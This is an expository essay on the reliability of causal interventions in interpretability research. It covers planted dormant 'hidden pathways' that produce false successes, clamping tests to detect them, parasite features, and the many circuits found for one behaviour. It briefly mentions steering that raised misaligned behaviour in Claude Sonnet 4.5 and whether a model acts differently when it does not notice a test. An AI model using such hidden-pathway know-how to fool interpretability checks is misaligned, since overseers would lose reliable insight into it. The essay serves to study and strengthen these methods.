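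A planted unit computes ReLU(u·x − b), where x is the input to a later feedforward layer and u is a chosen direction. The threshold b is slightly above the largest value that u·x takes on any benchmark prompt. The unit therefore outputs zero on all these prompts and leaves the model's answers unchanged, but an intervention that moves x further along u switches it on. When switched on, some units push the model towards one of the two answers.

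Liu and Chen built four kinds of pathway. In the "silent" kind, the new units act directly on the output. In the "hijack" kind, they drive one existing neuron outside its natural range, and in the "distributed" kind they do this to 64 neurons. In the "in-range" kind, they drive 128 neurons but keep each within its natural range, so only the combination of values is unnatural.

The researchers identified false successes by switching the pathways off and checking whether the model's answer changed back. They tested 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations, including ordinary patches, average differences and several forms of DAS.

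The obvious way to detect a false success is to measure how far the edited activation lies from natural ones at the same site. Liu and Chen scored each detector by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen false success a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5. These are the ranges across the four models on the gender task:

| Kind of pathway | Distance to nearest natural state | Clamping later neurons | Clamping after projection |
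|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0.21–0.38 | 0.83–0.89 | 0.82–0.88 |
| Hijack | 0.25–0.40 | 0.87–0.94 | 0.85–0.91 |
| Distributed | 0.31–0.44 | 0.82–0.94 | 0.82–0.93 |
| In-range | 0.25–0.46 | 0.39–0.70 | 0.48–0.85 |

Distance did worse than guessing in every model because the false successes were usually closer to natural states than the genuine ones were. A second measure, the distance from a flat surface fitted to nearby natural states, also did worse than guessing, scoring between 0.21 and 0.46. On subject-verb agreement, neither measure scored above 0.62. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking edit change the answer, while a genuine success often needs a larger edit. Grant and colleagues had proposed a more elaborate test, which adds the unnatural part of an edit to natural states to see whether the output changes. Its scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.87.

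Liu and Chen's own test examines effects downstream of the edited site. For every later feedforward neuron at the final token, they record the range of values it takes in natural runs that give the same answer. They repeat the edited run with each neuron clamped to its range and measure how much of the logit difference disappears. A departure from natural values that changes nothing downstream therefore does not count against an edit. Across both tasks, the test scored 0.82 to 1.00 on the first three kinds of pathway.

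Those scores overstate how well the test works, because clamping a planted silent unit to its natural range sets it to 0, which is almost the same operation that defines a false success. In the three larger models, the test scored only 0.39 to 0.70 on the in-range pathways, which are the real challenge. A second version can detect some unnatural combinations because it projects each layer's activations onto a surface fitted to similar natural states before clamping. It did considerably better in the Pythia models, but on the gender task it scored 0.57 in GPT-2 small and 0.48 in Qwen2.5-7B.

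Liu and Chen also trained interventions in models that already had a hidden pathway. They call a success pathway-dominated if the planted units supply more than half of the final logit difference. On the gender task, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes were pathway-dominated when it was trained with one of the first three kinds of pathway present. On the agreement task, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 small, where the natural signal is strong, but 47% to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. A high IIA in such a model can come almost entirely from computation that the model never uses on the benchmark prompts.

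Even a direction learned in the original model can be misleading if it is applied too strongly. Liu and Chen applied such directions at up to four times the usual strength in models with planted pathways. In the Pythia models, 39% to 63% of the resulting successes on the gender task were pathway-dominated, again for the first three kinds.

Training can also steer DAS away from the pathways. In GPT-2 small, penalising edits that made later activations unnatural for the target answer reduced the pathway-dominated share of successes on the gender task from at least 98.5% to under 5%. It also lowered the success rate from 94–98% to 87–89%. Grant and colleagues penalise the edited site itself, but given the results on distance, penalising later activations seems better. However, when Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the genuine directions, the penalty reduced the number of successes, but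 at least 92% of those that remained were still pathway-dominated.

### How often this happens in unmodified models

The planted pathways are easy to trigger by design, since their thresholds lie just beyond the natural range. They show what can go wrong but not how often it does, so Liu and Chen applied the clamping test to the same four models without planted pathways. They counted a success as suspicious if clamping removed more than the typical natural logit difference.

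For whole-site patches, average differences and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successes were suspicious in GPT-2 small and the two Pythia models, and none were suspicious in Qwen2.5-7B. The figures include indirect object identification for three of the four models.

The researchers then made DAS avoid both the direction it had first found and the site's main directions of variation. In Pythia-6.9B, restricted DAS still succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples when it had to avoid one main direction, and none of its 2,232 successes was suspicious. This suggests that successes under the restriction need not come from a hidden pathway, probably because the genuine information extends beyond the few directions that the researchers excluded.

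In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, 49 of 154 successes on the agreement task were suspicious when restricted DAS had to avoid one main direction, and 47 of 155 when it had to avoid four. On the gender task, the figures were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69. All the suspicious cases occurred at the final token and involved normally active neurons taking values outside their usual range. Restricted DAS succeeded on only about 6% of the agreement examples, so the suspicious cases were about 2% of all agreement attempts.

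Liu and Chen describe these cases only as candidates for hidden pathways, because no one knows the true mechanism in an unmodified model. Clamping can also overstate how much a decision depends on unusual activity, since later layers may respond to the clamping itself, as they do in self-repair.

The low rate for ordinary methods is reassuring only about hidden pathways in which single neurons leave their natural range. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of false successes of this kind, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of neuron activations was unnatural. The test also covers only feedforward neurons at the final token, so it can miss a pathway that runs through attention heads. Nobody yet knows how common these harder-to-detect pathways are.

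How much unnatural states matter depends on the claim. If an engineer only wants to know whether adding a vector makes a model refuse, it doesn't matter whether a hidden pathway produces the refusal. But practical work often depends on how the model behaves without the edit. The steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 is sound evidence that the edit raised misaligned behaviour to roughly 8%. To use that figure for deployment, as an estimate of how the model behaves when it doesn't notice a test, we have to assume that the edited model works like an unedited one that hasn't noticed.

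### Checking edited states against natural ones

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) checked their interventions against natural variation. They studied how Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, rates its confidence in an answer it has already given. They argue that the model forms a confidence signal at the line break right after the answer and retrieves it later to produce the rating.

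One experiment replaced the answer's tokens with averages, which made the model's confidence collapse. Restoring the clean activation at the line break in layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence. Restoring it at the next token recovered none (−1.4%).

To find out whether such edits were unnatural, the researchers compared the direction and length of the activation vectors before and after each one. They compared direction by cosine similarity, which is 1 when both vectors point the same way. They then compared these changes with the differences between natural activations across 3,000 trials, and report that all the edits stayed within natural variation.

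The strongest steering edits fell slightly outside the natural range. Their cosine similarities were 0.992 to 0.995, while 95% of natural pairs were above 0.997 or 0.998, depending on the token. The weaker steering edits, the patches and the ablations were all within the natural range.

The most useful part of the check compares edits at the line break with edits at the next token. Both sets of edits moved the activations about equally far, but only those at the line break affected confidence. General disruption from an unusual state would not explain this difference, but a hidden pathway that responds only to edits at the line break could.

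Closeness to natural states cannot rule out that possibility either, because Liu and Chen's false successes were often closer to natural states than the genuine successes were. Cosine similarity also barely distinguishes high-confidence trials from low-confidence ones, since even natural activations from different questions nearly always have a similarity above 0.997. The steering vectors call for particular caution because each is an average difference between two groups of trials, like the vector that triggered a silent unit in Grant and colleagues' example.

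This problem affects another of Kumaran and colleagues' experiments less. They replaced the activation at the line break with one from a different question. Copying an activation from a low-confidence trial into a high-confidence trial lowered the rating more than copying one from another high-confidence trial did. The model had produced every copied activation on a real input, although the combination with the rest of the new prompt was still unnatural.

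Liu and Chen's clamping test could take the check further. Researchers would record the range of each later feedforward neuron's activity in natural runs that end in a given confidence rating, then keep the neurons within those ranges during the edited run. If the effect on confidence disappeared, the edit probably worked through unusual activity. If the effect survived, it would not depend on any single neuron leaving its natural range, but it could still depend on an unnatural combination of neuron activity.

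## How freely the variables may be chosen

Even an edit that keeps every activation within its natural range is evidence for an algorithm only relative to a choice of coordinates. A layer with 768 units computes 768 numbers, but any invertible function turns them into 768 other numbers that carry the same information, and there are infinitely many such functions. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that a causal abstraction of a network carries over to any invertible re-description of the network, and that exact agreement under interventions does not by itself determine where in the network each variable of the algorithm is.

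Researchers therefore have to limit the alignment maps they accept. Most accept only linear maps, such as the rotations that DAS learns, because they assume that networks store each variable along directions in activation space. Critics doubt that this assumption always holds, and also that allowing only linear maps is a strict enough limit.

### Fitting any algorithm to any network

Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that if researchers accept every invertible map, the choice of algorithm hardly matters. Some alignment map will make an algorithm an abstraction of a network whenever these conditions hold:

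- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that someone could in principle number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Texts are countable because each is a finite string of tokens.
- No layer loses information, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
- Every output is reachable from every layer. For each possible answer, some setting of the layer's activations makes the network give that answer.
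- The network has enough layers and units, in the right order, to give each variable of the algorithm its own unit and still have one to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers every patch whose values come from runs on real inputs, which is the kind that DAS uses.

Most of these conditions are mild for language models. A ReLU layer can lose information by turning all negative numbers into zero, but Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights and unlimited numerical precision keeps all inputs distinct with probability 1. A model with a very large vocabulary may be unable to produce some of its tokens, though earlier work found this is rare.

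A small example shows why the theorem holds. Suppose a network takes whole numbers from 1 to 99 and outputs whether the number is even. One layer has two units. The first holds the input x, and the second holds 1 if x is even and −1 if it is odd. The rest of the network uses only the second unit.

An absurd algorithm for the same task first records whether x is greater than 10, then checks the record against x. It reports correctly whether x is even if the record is right, and gives the wrong answer otherwise. On ordinary inputs the record is always right, so the algorithm solves the task, but the network never compares x with 10.

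We can still build a map that aligns the two. The map gives each ordinary state two new coordinates, both equal to x. We assign the first coordinate to the record and leave the second unassigned. Copying the first coordinate from a run on 20 into a run on 4 then gives the pair (20, 4). No ordinary state has unequal coordinates, so we can choose which activations this pair stands for. The copied record wrongly implies that 4 is greater than 10, so the algorithm answers "odd". We therefore choose activations whose second unit is −1.

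| Base input | Source of the record | Algorithm's answer | New coordinates | Activations we choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | odd (record wrong) | (20, 4) | (20.04, −1) |
| 20 | 12 | even (record right) | (12, 20) | (12.20, 1) |
| 7 | 30 | even (record wrong) | (30, 7) | (30.07, 1) |

The decimals make each choice unique and keep it apart from the ordinary states, whose first unit is always a whole number. If we do the same for all 9,702 pairs of different inputs, the absurd algorithm has an IIA of 100%.

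The general proof uses the same trick in each layer. The map makes each coordinate carry complete information about the state, so any coordinate can stand for any variable. Mixing coordinates from different runs produces combinations that never occur naturally, and the map sends each one to an unused state that leads to the answer the algorithm requires. A small enough change to a state that clearly favours one answer does not alter the answer, so uncountably many states lead to each answer. Only countably many combinations need a state, so the unused states never run out.

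To build the map, we had to run the absurd algorithm ourselves on every pair of inputs, so the map already contains the answers. The perfect score comes from that work and is almost no evidence about how the network recognises even numbers.

### What researchers can find by training

The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that gradient descent could find it from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues tested whether it could by replacing DAS's rotation with a reversible neural network, which can also bend and stretch activation space.

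They first repeated the experiment on the same-or-different task. With rotations, the algorithm that stores both relations again fitted the first layer well and the third badly. With reversible networks, it fitted all three layers almost perfectly. The two relations therefore appear to be available early and disappear later when the map is a rotation, but not when it is a reversible network. The most flexible maps even reached an IIA of over 80% on the first layer of a network with random weights.

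Their second task was indirect object identification, with Pythia models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. In "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the names so far follow the order ABB, so the next name should be A, which is "Juana". The reversible networks reached an IIA of 100% on untrained models of every size.

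This result goes beyond the theorem, which applies only to networks that solve the task. Untrained models cannot solve it, and the two smallest models never learn to, so the map must have supplied an ability that these networks lacked.

One algorithm, which solves the same-or-different task by storing the identity of the first object, stayed near chance (50% IIA) with every map. The theorem suggests that a suitable map should exist, so Sutter and colleagues looked for the reason. They found that the map could fit a small training set but not a large one. IIA on the training examples exceeded 99% with 1,000 examples but did not rise above 55% with 1.28 million.

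No two of 1.28 million random inputs produced the same activations in any of ten repetitions, so the information was still in the network. But training had pushed together the activations of inputs that differed only in their objects. Before the first layer, the closest pair of inputs with different relations was about twice as far apart as the closest pair with the same relations. By the third layer, it was about 45 times as far apart. A map that recovers the first object would therefore have to magnify tiny differences very precisely.

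Geiger, Harding and Icard cite these experiments as evidence that the maps in the theorem are "strikingly difficult" to find. That is right for the first-object algorithm but misleading in general, because the flexible maps did very well with the other algorithms, including on networks that had learned nothing.

The learned maps also worked on new test examples, so they had not simply memorised their training data. But when Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, IIA on the indirect-object task was low. The even-number example has the same weakness in an extreme form, because what we did for inputs up to 99 does not determine where the map should send a combination that includes 120.

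Linear maps seem to be a better guide than nonlinear ones to what the network does. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the indirect-object task after about 3,000 training steps. The linear maps' IIA roughly followed the model's own accuracy, whereas the IIA was almost perfect from the start when the map was an eight-layer reversible network. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot turn it into a formal argument for linear maps. Sometimes even a linear map's IIA was higher than the model's accuracy, so the linear map may also have learned part of the task.

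Researchers who used probes had the same problem, and moving to interventions has not removed it. A powerful enough classifier can learn to compute a property itself from activations that merely identify the input. Researchers proposed several remedies, such as measuring how well the classifier can memorise arbitrary labels, but never agreed on how to trade its accuracy against its complexity.

### How linear maps can join unrelated directions

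The answer-sheet construction does not work if maps must be linear. But linear maps can still mislead, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues found in their work on parasite features.

Suppose a layer has one coordinate for the gender of a sentence's subject and another for its grammatical number, and the model writes a plural verb if the number coordinate is above 0. "The man" produces the state (−3, −1) and "the woman" produces (3, −1). Both subjects are singular, so the model continues both sentences with "is".

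A rotation of 45 degrees gives a new coordinate along the diagonal direction (1, 1). The two states differ by (6, 0), and the part of this difference that lies along the diagonal is (3, 3). Copying the diagonal coordinate from "woman" into "man" therefore gives

(−3, −1) + (3, 3) = (0, 2),

and the model writes "are". Copying it the other way gives (3, −1) − (3, 3) = (0, −4), and the model writes "is".

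Gender has no effect on the verb in this model, but a researcher who ran only these two patches might conclude that the model has a variable that makes verbs plural after feminine subjects. The patch turns a difference in gender into a change in number. The model uses the number coordinate in ordinary sentences, so the effect doesn't require a dormant pathway. Copying the whole state from "woman" would expose the mistake, because it gives (3, −1) and leaves the verb as "is".

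Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature. It combines two directions that have no causal connection in the model's own computation. Natural states separate along the discriminative direction according to some property of the input. A large enough push along the steering direction changes the output.

The general formula for patching one coordinate under an invertible linear map is

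h′ = h + (r · (s − h)) w,

where h and s are the activations on the base and the source. The patch measures their difference along r and adds a corresponding amount of w. In a rotation r and w are the same direction, so our patch had to use the diagonal for both. Other linear maps allow them to differ. A researcher could then measure gender alone and convert each unit of difference into k units of number, for almost any k.

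This freedom leads to the conditions of their theorem. There must be a discriminative direction and a steering direction, and the two must not be parallel. Also, some k must be large enough for patches between classes to change the output, but small enough for patches within a class to leave it alone. This is possible if

(m + t) / 2d < g / c.

Here every natural state lies more than d from zero along the discriminative direction, on the side that belongs to its class. A steering coordinate above t or below −t determines the output. The largest absolute value of any natural state's steering coordinate is m, and g is the smallest gap between any of these absolute values and t. The largest difference along the discriminative direction between two states of the same class is c.

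Suppose that gender coordinates lie between 2.6 and 3 for women and between −3 and −2.6 for men, and that every number coordinate is −1. We can take d = 2.5, c = 0.4, m = 1, t = 0.5 and g = 0.5. Then k can take any value in the wide range between 0.3 and 1.25.

The conditions are stricter for rotations because rotations cannot amplify the difference. d must be greater than m + t, and the spreads within each class along the two directions must add up to less than 2g. The example meets both conditions, since 2.5 is greater than 1.5 and 0.4 is less than 1.

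The proof also requires that the network already give the algorithm's answers on ordinary inputs, a condition missing from the theorem. A patch from one sentence about a woman into another leaves the verb singular, as the proof requires, but the gender rule predicts a plural verb. If the test included such patches and compared their results with the rule's predictions, they would be evidence against the rule. Parasites are more worrying when their algorithms give the right answers on ordinary inputs.

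### Gender agreement and the carried one

Sutter, Yao and colleagues looked for both kinds in real models. Each map they used was a rotation followed by an invertible linear map on just two of the rotated coordinates, so it was only slightly more flexible than a rotation.

They first trained such maps to make Pythia-1b use singular verbs after masculine subjects and plural verbs after feminine ones. The patches had strong effects on sentence pairs held out of training. In Qwen2-1.5B, patches at the best layer typically multiplied the odds of the desired verb by about 17 with the flexible maps and about 8 with rotations. In GPT-2 medium, rotations multiplied the odds by about 13, slightly more than the flexible maps did. So the standard form of DAS, which uses rotations, can find a rule that no competent speaker would follow.

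Nobody would seriously propose the gender rule, but researchers had expected to find the variable in the second case. Llama 3.1 8B answers more than 99% of two-digit addition problems correctly. An obvious algorithm adds the ones digits, records whether there is a 1 to carry, and includes it when adding the tens digits. The sum 27 + 64 has a carry, because 7 + 4 is 11. If we replace the carry with its value from 18 + 11, where there is none, the answer should fall from 91 to 81.

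Earlier work with rotations had failed to find the carry variable. With the slightly more flexible maps, patches for this variable worked, and they worked best in layer 20. By the usual standard, this would be good evidence that the model stores a carry there.

To interpret the map, the researchers moved the model's state to many points in the plane of the two coordinates and recorded how the answer changed. Problems with a carry and problems without one formed two groups along one diagonal, but both groups lay in a region where the answer stayed the same. Moving the state along the other diagonal raised or lowered the answer by 10. In the same plot for subject-verb agreement, sentences with singular subjects and sentences with plural subjects each lay in the region for the matching verb form.

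They then removed both coordinates from the layer, and accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions instead left it at 99.12% on average. About 45% of random pairs of ones digits produce a carry, so removing an essential carry variable should have lowered accuracy far more. The researchers acknowledge that self-repair could hide some of the damage, and the test covers only one layer.

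Their most persuasive result is that the procedure also works for numbers other than 10. Using the same difference between problems with and without a carry, they trained maps to change the answer by each number from 1 to 9, and every map worked on at least 96.6% of tests. No sensible method of addition has a carry worth 7. If the procedure can connect the carry to any of these changes, its success with 10 is very weak evidence that Llama makes that connection itself.

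These results undermine the inference from a high IIA to a carry variable in those two coordinates. Llama may still use a carry variable in another layer, or store one in a form that linear maps cannot isolate.

### The old triviality arguments and a new reply

Philosophers met a similar problem in the older debate about what makes a physical object a computer. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton, a simple kind of abstract machine. John Searle suggested similarly in 1992 that the wall behind him was running a word processor. A rock, for example, passes through a series of physical states as it warms in the sun. If a program goes through states A, B and A, we can label the rock's first and third states A and its second state B, and the rock has then "run" the program.

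The usual reply is that a computer must also respond correctly when its inputs or internal states change. The labels for the rock don't specify how it would respond to such changes. Many hoped that Chalmers's requirement on the causal relations among a system's parts would exclude the rock.

Geiger, Harding and Icard recognise that the 2025 theorem revives the problem in a stronger form, because the strange alignment maps also satisfy these causal requirements. They consider excluding such maps either by requiring variables to be natural in some metaphysical sense, or by deciding on independent grounds what the network's states represent and accepting only algorithms that respect this. Both go beyond the interventionist theory of explanation, which requires only control and answers about what would happen if things were different. They say that even a contrived map fully meets that standard,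 because it specifies exactly which edit to make for each intervention on the algorithm and lets us change one variable without disturbing the others.

As with the same-or-different circuit earlier, they count this as implementation but not necessarily as a good explanation. They also suggest using the theorem as a recipe for controlling networks. This is less attractive in the even-number example because, to choose the edit for the pair (20, 4), we first had to work out that the algorithm would answer "odd" and then find activations that produce that answer. Anyone who can do this could control the network just as well without the algorithm.

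Their main answer is that explanations should generalise. Researchers observe only a small part of what a network does, and they want to predict the rest. They may also want to predict how the network will behave after more training. Tasks such as summarising a text have no complete list of inputs on which to check an algorithm.

An alignment map has found something important in a network if new inputs produce the right values of the variable without any adjustment to the map. Geiger, Harding and Icard think this will happen only if the variable corresponds to something "native" to how the network works. We could test an explanation of a child's behaviour in a similar way. Suppose a child can judge whether two pairs of pictures are alike when the pictures show shapes and faces. If the child does this by comparing two judgements of sameness, one for each pair, and can tell an up arrow from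 a down arrow, then the child should also succeed with pairs of arrows. If the child fails, we would conclude that the explanation was too broad.

They cite some evidence for this view. Jing Huang and colleagues (2025) used linear maps to locate causal variables and found that these variables helped predict how well a model would do on altered versions of a task. For example, a model that can tell whether a price lies between two numbers might be tested with prices in an unfamiliar currency. The failure of the flexible maps on new names also fits this view.

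But a parasite feature can generalise to words that were not in its training data. In another experiment, Sutter, Yao and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and asked for the sentiment. They trained a map to connect the topic of the sentence, food or entertainment, to its sentiment, then tested it with new nouns and adjectives. Switching the topic between food and entertainment still multiplied the odds of the chosen sentiment by about 37, although the adjectives should have determined the answer.

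This is because both directions already exist in the model. Llama can distinguish food from entertainment for new nouns, and positive from negative for new adjectives, so a patch that joins the two directions also works for new words. Only the connection between them comes from the patch, and testing the same patch on more sentences will not reveal that.

We can do better by checking predictions about runs without edits. If food made Llama report a negative sentiment, it would do so after "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding". We can test the gender rule just by checking which verb the model writes after "The woman next to the counter". Correct answers are less help with the carry, because any correct method of addition gives the same sums. But Llama makes a few mistakes, and if it uses the proposed carry variable, some of them should occur when the variable has the wrong value. Those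 answers should be off by 10.

### Which limits have independent support

A limit on alignment maps needs some justification besides the scores it produces. Otherwise, a researcher could relax the limit whenever an algorithm failed to fit. The choice of limit can change the result, as it did for the carry variable, which a search over rotations missed but a search over a slightly larger class of maps found.

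The strictest common limit is to allow only groups of whole units as variables. This limit has some support in layers where a non-linear function such as ReLU acts on each unit separately, but it is too strict for many trained networks. On the same-or-different task, a search over whole units missed an alignment that a search over rotations found easily.

Another reason to prefer linear maps, which does not depend on IIA, is that a network layer can typically read any linear direction in one step, because it begins by multiplying its input by a table of weights. Extracting a complicated curved pattern would take more computation. Neuroscientists reason similarly when they treat information that a linear model can decode as easy for other parts of the brain to use. This is a good reason to think that later layers *could* use a linear feature, but it is not evidence that they do, as the gender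 direction in our example illustrates.

The limit to linear maps may also exclude some variables that a network actually uses. Róbert Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences and found that the networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position as the size of the activation along that direction. Suppose that the first symbol has size 1 and the second has size 0.1. The sequence A, A then gives 1.1 along A's direction, and A, B gives 1 along A's direction and 0.1 along B's. No fixed direction holds the second symbol alone, so a linear map cannot separate it from the first.

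People sometimes give another kind of example, such as the finding that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. This is weaker evidence against linear maps, because a circle fits in a plane and a rotation can assign the plane's two coordinates to one variable. Geiger, Harding and Icard say they know of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that needs a non-linear map.

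Some researchers also limit the strength of linear maps. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), the maps between a network's activations and a simpler representation may not make any vector longer, so they cannot amplify small differences. This limit would still allow the gender rule, because we needed only a rotation, which leaves every length unchanged.

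A more useful limit comes from what it means for a network to represent something. Geiger, Harding and Icard, like Millière and Buckner, require both that a state carry information about a property and that the system use *that information* to do its task. The diagonal coordinate in our example carries information about gender, since it is lower for "man" than for "woman". Changing the coordinate also changes the verb, but the model does not use the information about gender, because the verb depends only on the part of the coordinate that concerns number. IIA can therefore be high even when the model does not use some of the information that a state carries.

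Woodward's condition M4 leads to the same test. The diagonal patch violates M4 as an intervention on gender because it also changes number, just as the edit to two overlapping features did. An intervention that satisfies M4 would change gender from −3 to 3 and leave number at −1. The verb would then stay singular, so gender would no longer appear to affect it.

This limit has better support than a preference for simple maps, because it follows from what interventionists already mean by changing one cause at a time. But it requires us to identify the directions for gender and number separately before testing the combined variable, which is harder in a layer with thousands of coordinates than in an invented example with two. Sutter, Yao and colleagues do not have a general definition of when two directions are causally unrelated, but they suggest it should usually be enough that the directions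 concern unrelated features of the data, or that moving along one does not alter the effect of the other.

They still recommend trying more flexible maps when simple ones fail, because some variables may not be linear. A researcher who uses one can plot how the output changes across the new coordinates, remove those coordinates to see if performance drops, and train the same kind of map to produce a nonsensical effect. If the map can make a carry worth 7 as easily as a carry worth 10, its success should not count as evidence for either.

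## Whether interventions single out one mechanism

Even if researchers patch only with natural activations and let only whole units, or groups of them, stand for an algorithm's variables, more than one explanation could pass their tests. In a very small network, a computer can check every candidate explanation and count how many pass. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for networks that compute logical functions of two inputs.

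### Counting the explanations

The researchers followed two strategies. In the circuit-first strategy, they looked for a part of the network that gives the right answers by itself, then worked out what each of its units computes. Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2 small in roughly this way. In the algorithm-first strategy, they started from a written algorithm and searched for units that behave like its variables under patching, as DAS does with directions.

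The main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each. It computes exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. For the circuit-first search, Méloux and colleagues tried every sub-network by itself and found 85 that made no mistakes. They then listed every way of reading the units in each of these circuits as logic gates that fitted the activations, which gave 45,543 readings, an average of 535.8 per circuit. For the algorithm-first search, they tried only two algorithms. Both fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 different places.

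The larger number is less worrying than it looks, because the circuit-first search never patches anything. A circuit passes if it still gives the right answers when the rest of the network is removed, and an interpretation of the circuit passes if it fits the activations. The 159 matches are a more serious problem for anyone who relies on interventions, because each had an IIA of 100%.

The researchers then trained many more networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. These medians exclude networks where a search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match in the algorithm-first search, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit-first counts are too low because the search skipped circuits that used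 70% or more of the network.

Networks trained on several logical functions at once had fewer explanations for each, though the decline stopped at about four functions. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the average number of readings per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400. The noise had no clear effect on the results of the algorithm-first search. Training to a very low error modestly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted. Some networks with random weights compute a logic gate by chance, and these also had multiple explanations.

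Nobody can list every circuit in a large network, but Méloux and colleagues found a way to set a minimum on the number of working ones. They trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and searched only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 working circuits. Any working circuit in the earlier layers can continue through any of these, so if the whole network has a working circuit, it has at least 3,209. Some of the 3,209 circuits they found may differ only by a connection that does nothing.

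### Which alternatives matter

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they name different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different parts of the network, though only some of these differences matter.

Some of the rivals are the same mechanism described differently. Of 56 formulas for XOR tested on one network, four fitted. One of these is "not both, and at least one", and another is "neither both nor none". The first uses variables for "not both" and "at least one", and the second uses their negations, "both" and "none". Each variable is in the same place in the network as its negation, so the two formulas differ only in which value we call true. The remaining two formulas are related in the same way, which leaves two algorithms instead of four. This kind of non-uniqueness is harmless, since no experiment could distinguish the two descriptions.

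Several algorithms for one circuit can be a real disagreement. One circuit in the same network had 24 readings, two of which differ only at the output. Call the two units in its second hidden layer M₁ and M₂:

| Inputs | M₁ | M₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Exactly one is 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The output can be read as "not M₁" or as "M₂ and not M₁". These readings agree on every row because M₁ and M₂ are never both 0. But we can make both variables 0 by running the network on two 1s and copying M₁ from a run with exactly one 1. The output should then be 1 under the first reading and 0 under the second, so a single patch with a natural value would refute one of them. At least one of this circuit's 24 readings therefore remains only because nobody ran the patch.

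Finding one algorithm at several locations can also be harmless. If one unit passes a value to another, which passes it on to the output, patching either unit has the same effect. Both units are stages on one route, so both are correct locations for the variable. Parallel copies, like units A and B in the earlier network, do matter to anyone who wants to remove the information.

If a network has several circuits for one behaviour, that is a problem for someone who wants to switch the behaviour off, but not for someone who only wants to predict ordinary outputs.

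Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation has to be unique. They note that a pragmatist need not insist on uniqueness, and that physicists accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. This comparison fits "not both" and "both" well but fits the two readings of M₁ and M₂ badly, because those readings predict different results for an experiment that anyone can run.

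Preferring the smallest circuit is not enough for researchers who want a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues question why a completely different explanation should be rejected for having one more unit. They suggest a stricter use of causal abstraction, in which an explanation must account for every state of the network and any omissions must be justified. They also suggest testing each explanation in several ways.

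### Different circuits in language models

Language models also produce many circuits for one behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu et al., 2026) studied five Pythia models on a copying task. Given a prompt such as "A B C D … A B C", the model should answer "D". The letters here stand for unrelated words. Four conditions each used words from a different band of frequency in the training data, and a fifth mixed the bands.

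An automated search found the circuits by removing connections whose signals could be replaced with little change in the output. Three searches for each condition and model gave 75 circuits. Circuits from different bands looked different. In the largest model, two such circuits shared on average only 37% of their combined connections. This might suggest that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

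But circuits from the same band differed almost as much. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three searches of a band. Even so, a circuit from one search was 99% to 102% as accurate on another search's prompts as on its own.

Makou and colleagues then looked at connections that appeared for one band only. Adding these to the connections shared by all five conditions raised accuracy on the other conditions by 81% to 97% as much as on the band itself. In every model but the smallest, connections selected in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy. Keeping only those selected in all five was far too strict, leaving just 14% of the accuracy in the largest model. The model apparently has several interchangeable connections that do the same job, and each search keeps a different selection of them.

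To check whether these tests would detect two mechanisms in one model, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token of the prompt. Under one rule the model copies from the prompt, and under the other it recalls an answer from a table it memorised in training. In six models, ablation confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and recall on feedforward layers. Circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their connections, while circuits for different rules shared 21%. The connections specific to one rule did not contribute to the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are as separate as these.

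Other evidence is weaker. The researchers also patched the whole residual stream from one band into another, and the model's answer followed the patch at least 94% of the time in the four larger models. But the patches worked best in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24, where the stream probably holds a nearly finished answer, so they are weak evidence of how the model found it. The circuits were also not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on common words, while those from the two more common bands scored 72% on rare words. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits.

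The paper gives three possible reasons for finding different circuits: the search may be unstable, several small circuits may do equally well, or the model may have several independent pathways. The results support the first two and are compatible with the third. Only the third would be a fact about the model's own mechanism, and testing it would mean ablating several of the circuits in one model.

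*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that examples of a single task can rely on different mechanisms, which a search over the whole task may merge into one circuit. It recommends grouping examples by mechanism before interpreting anything. The grouping depends on estimated effects for each example, so errors in those estimates can put examples in the wrong group.

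### Comparing algorithms without naming them

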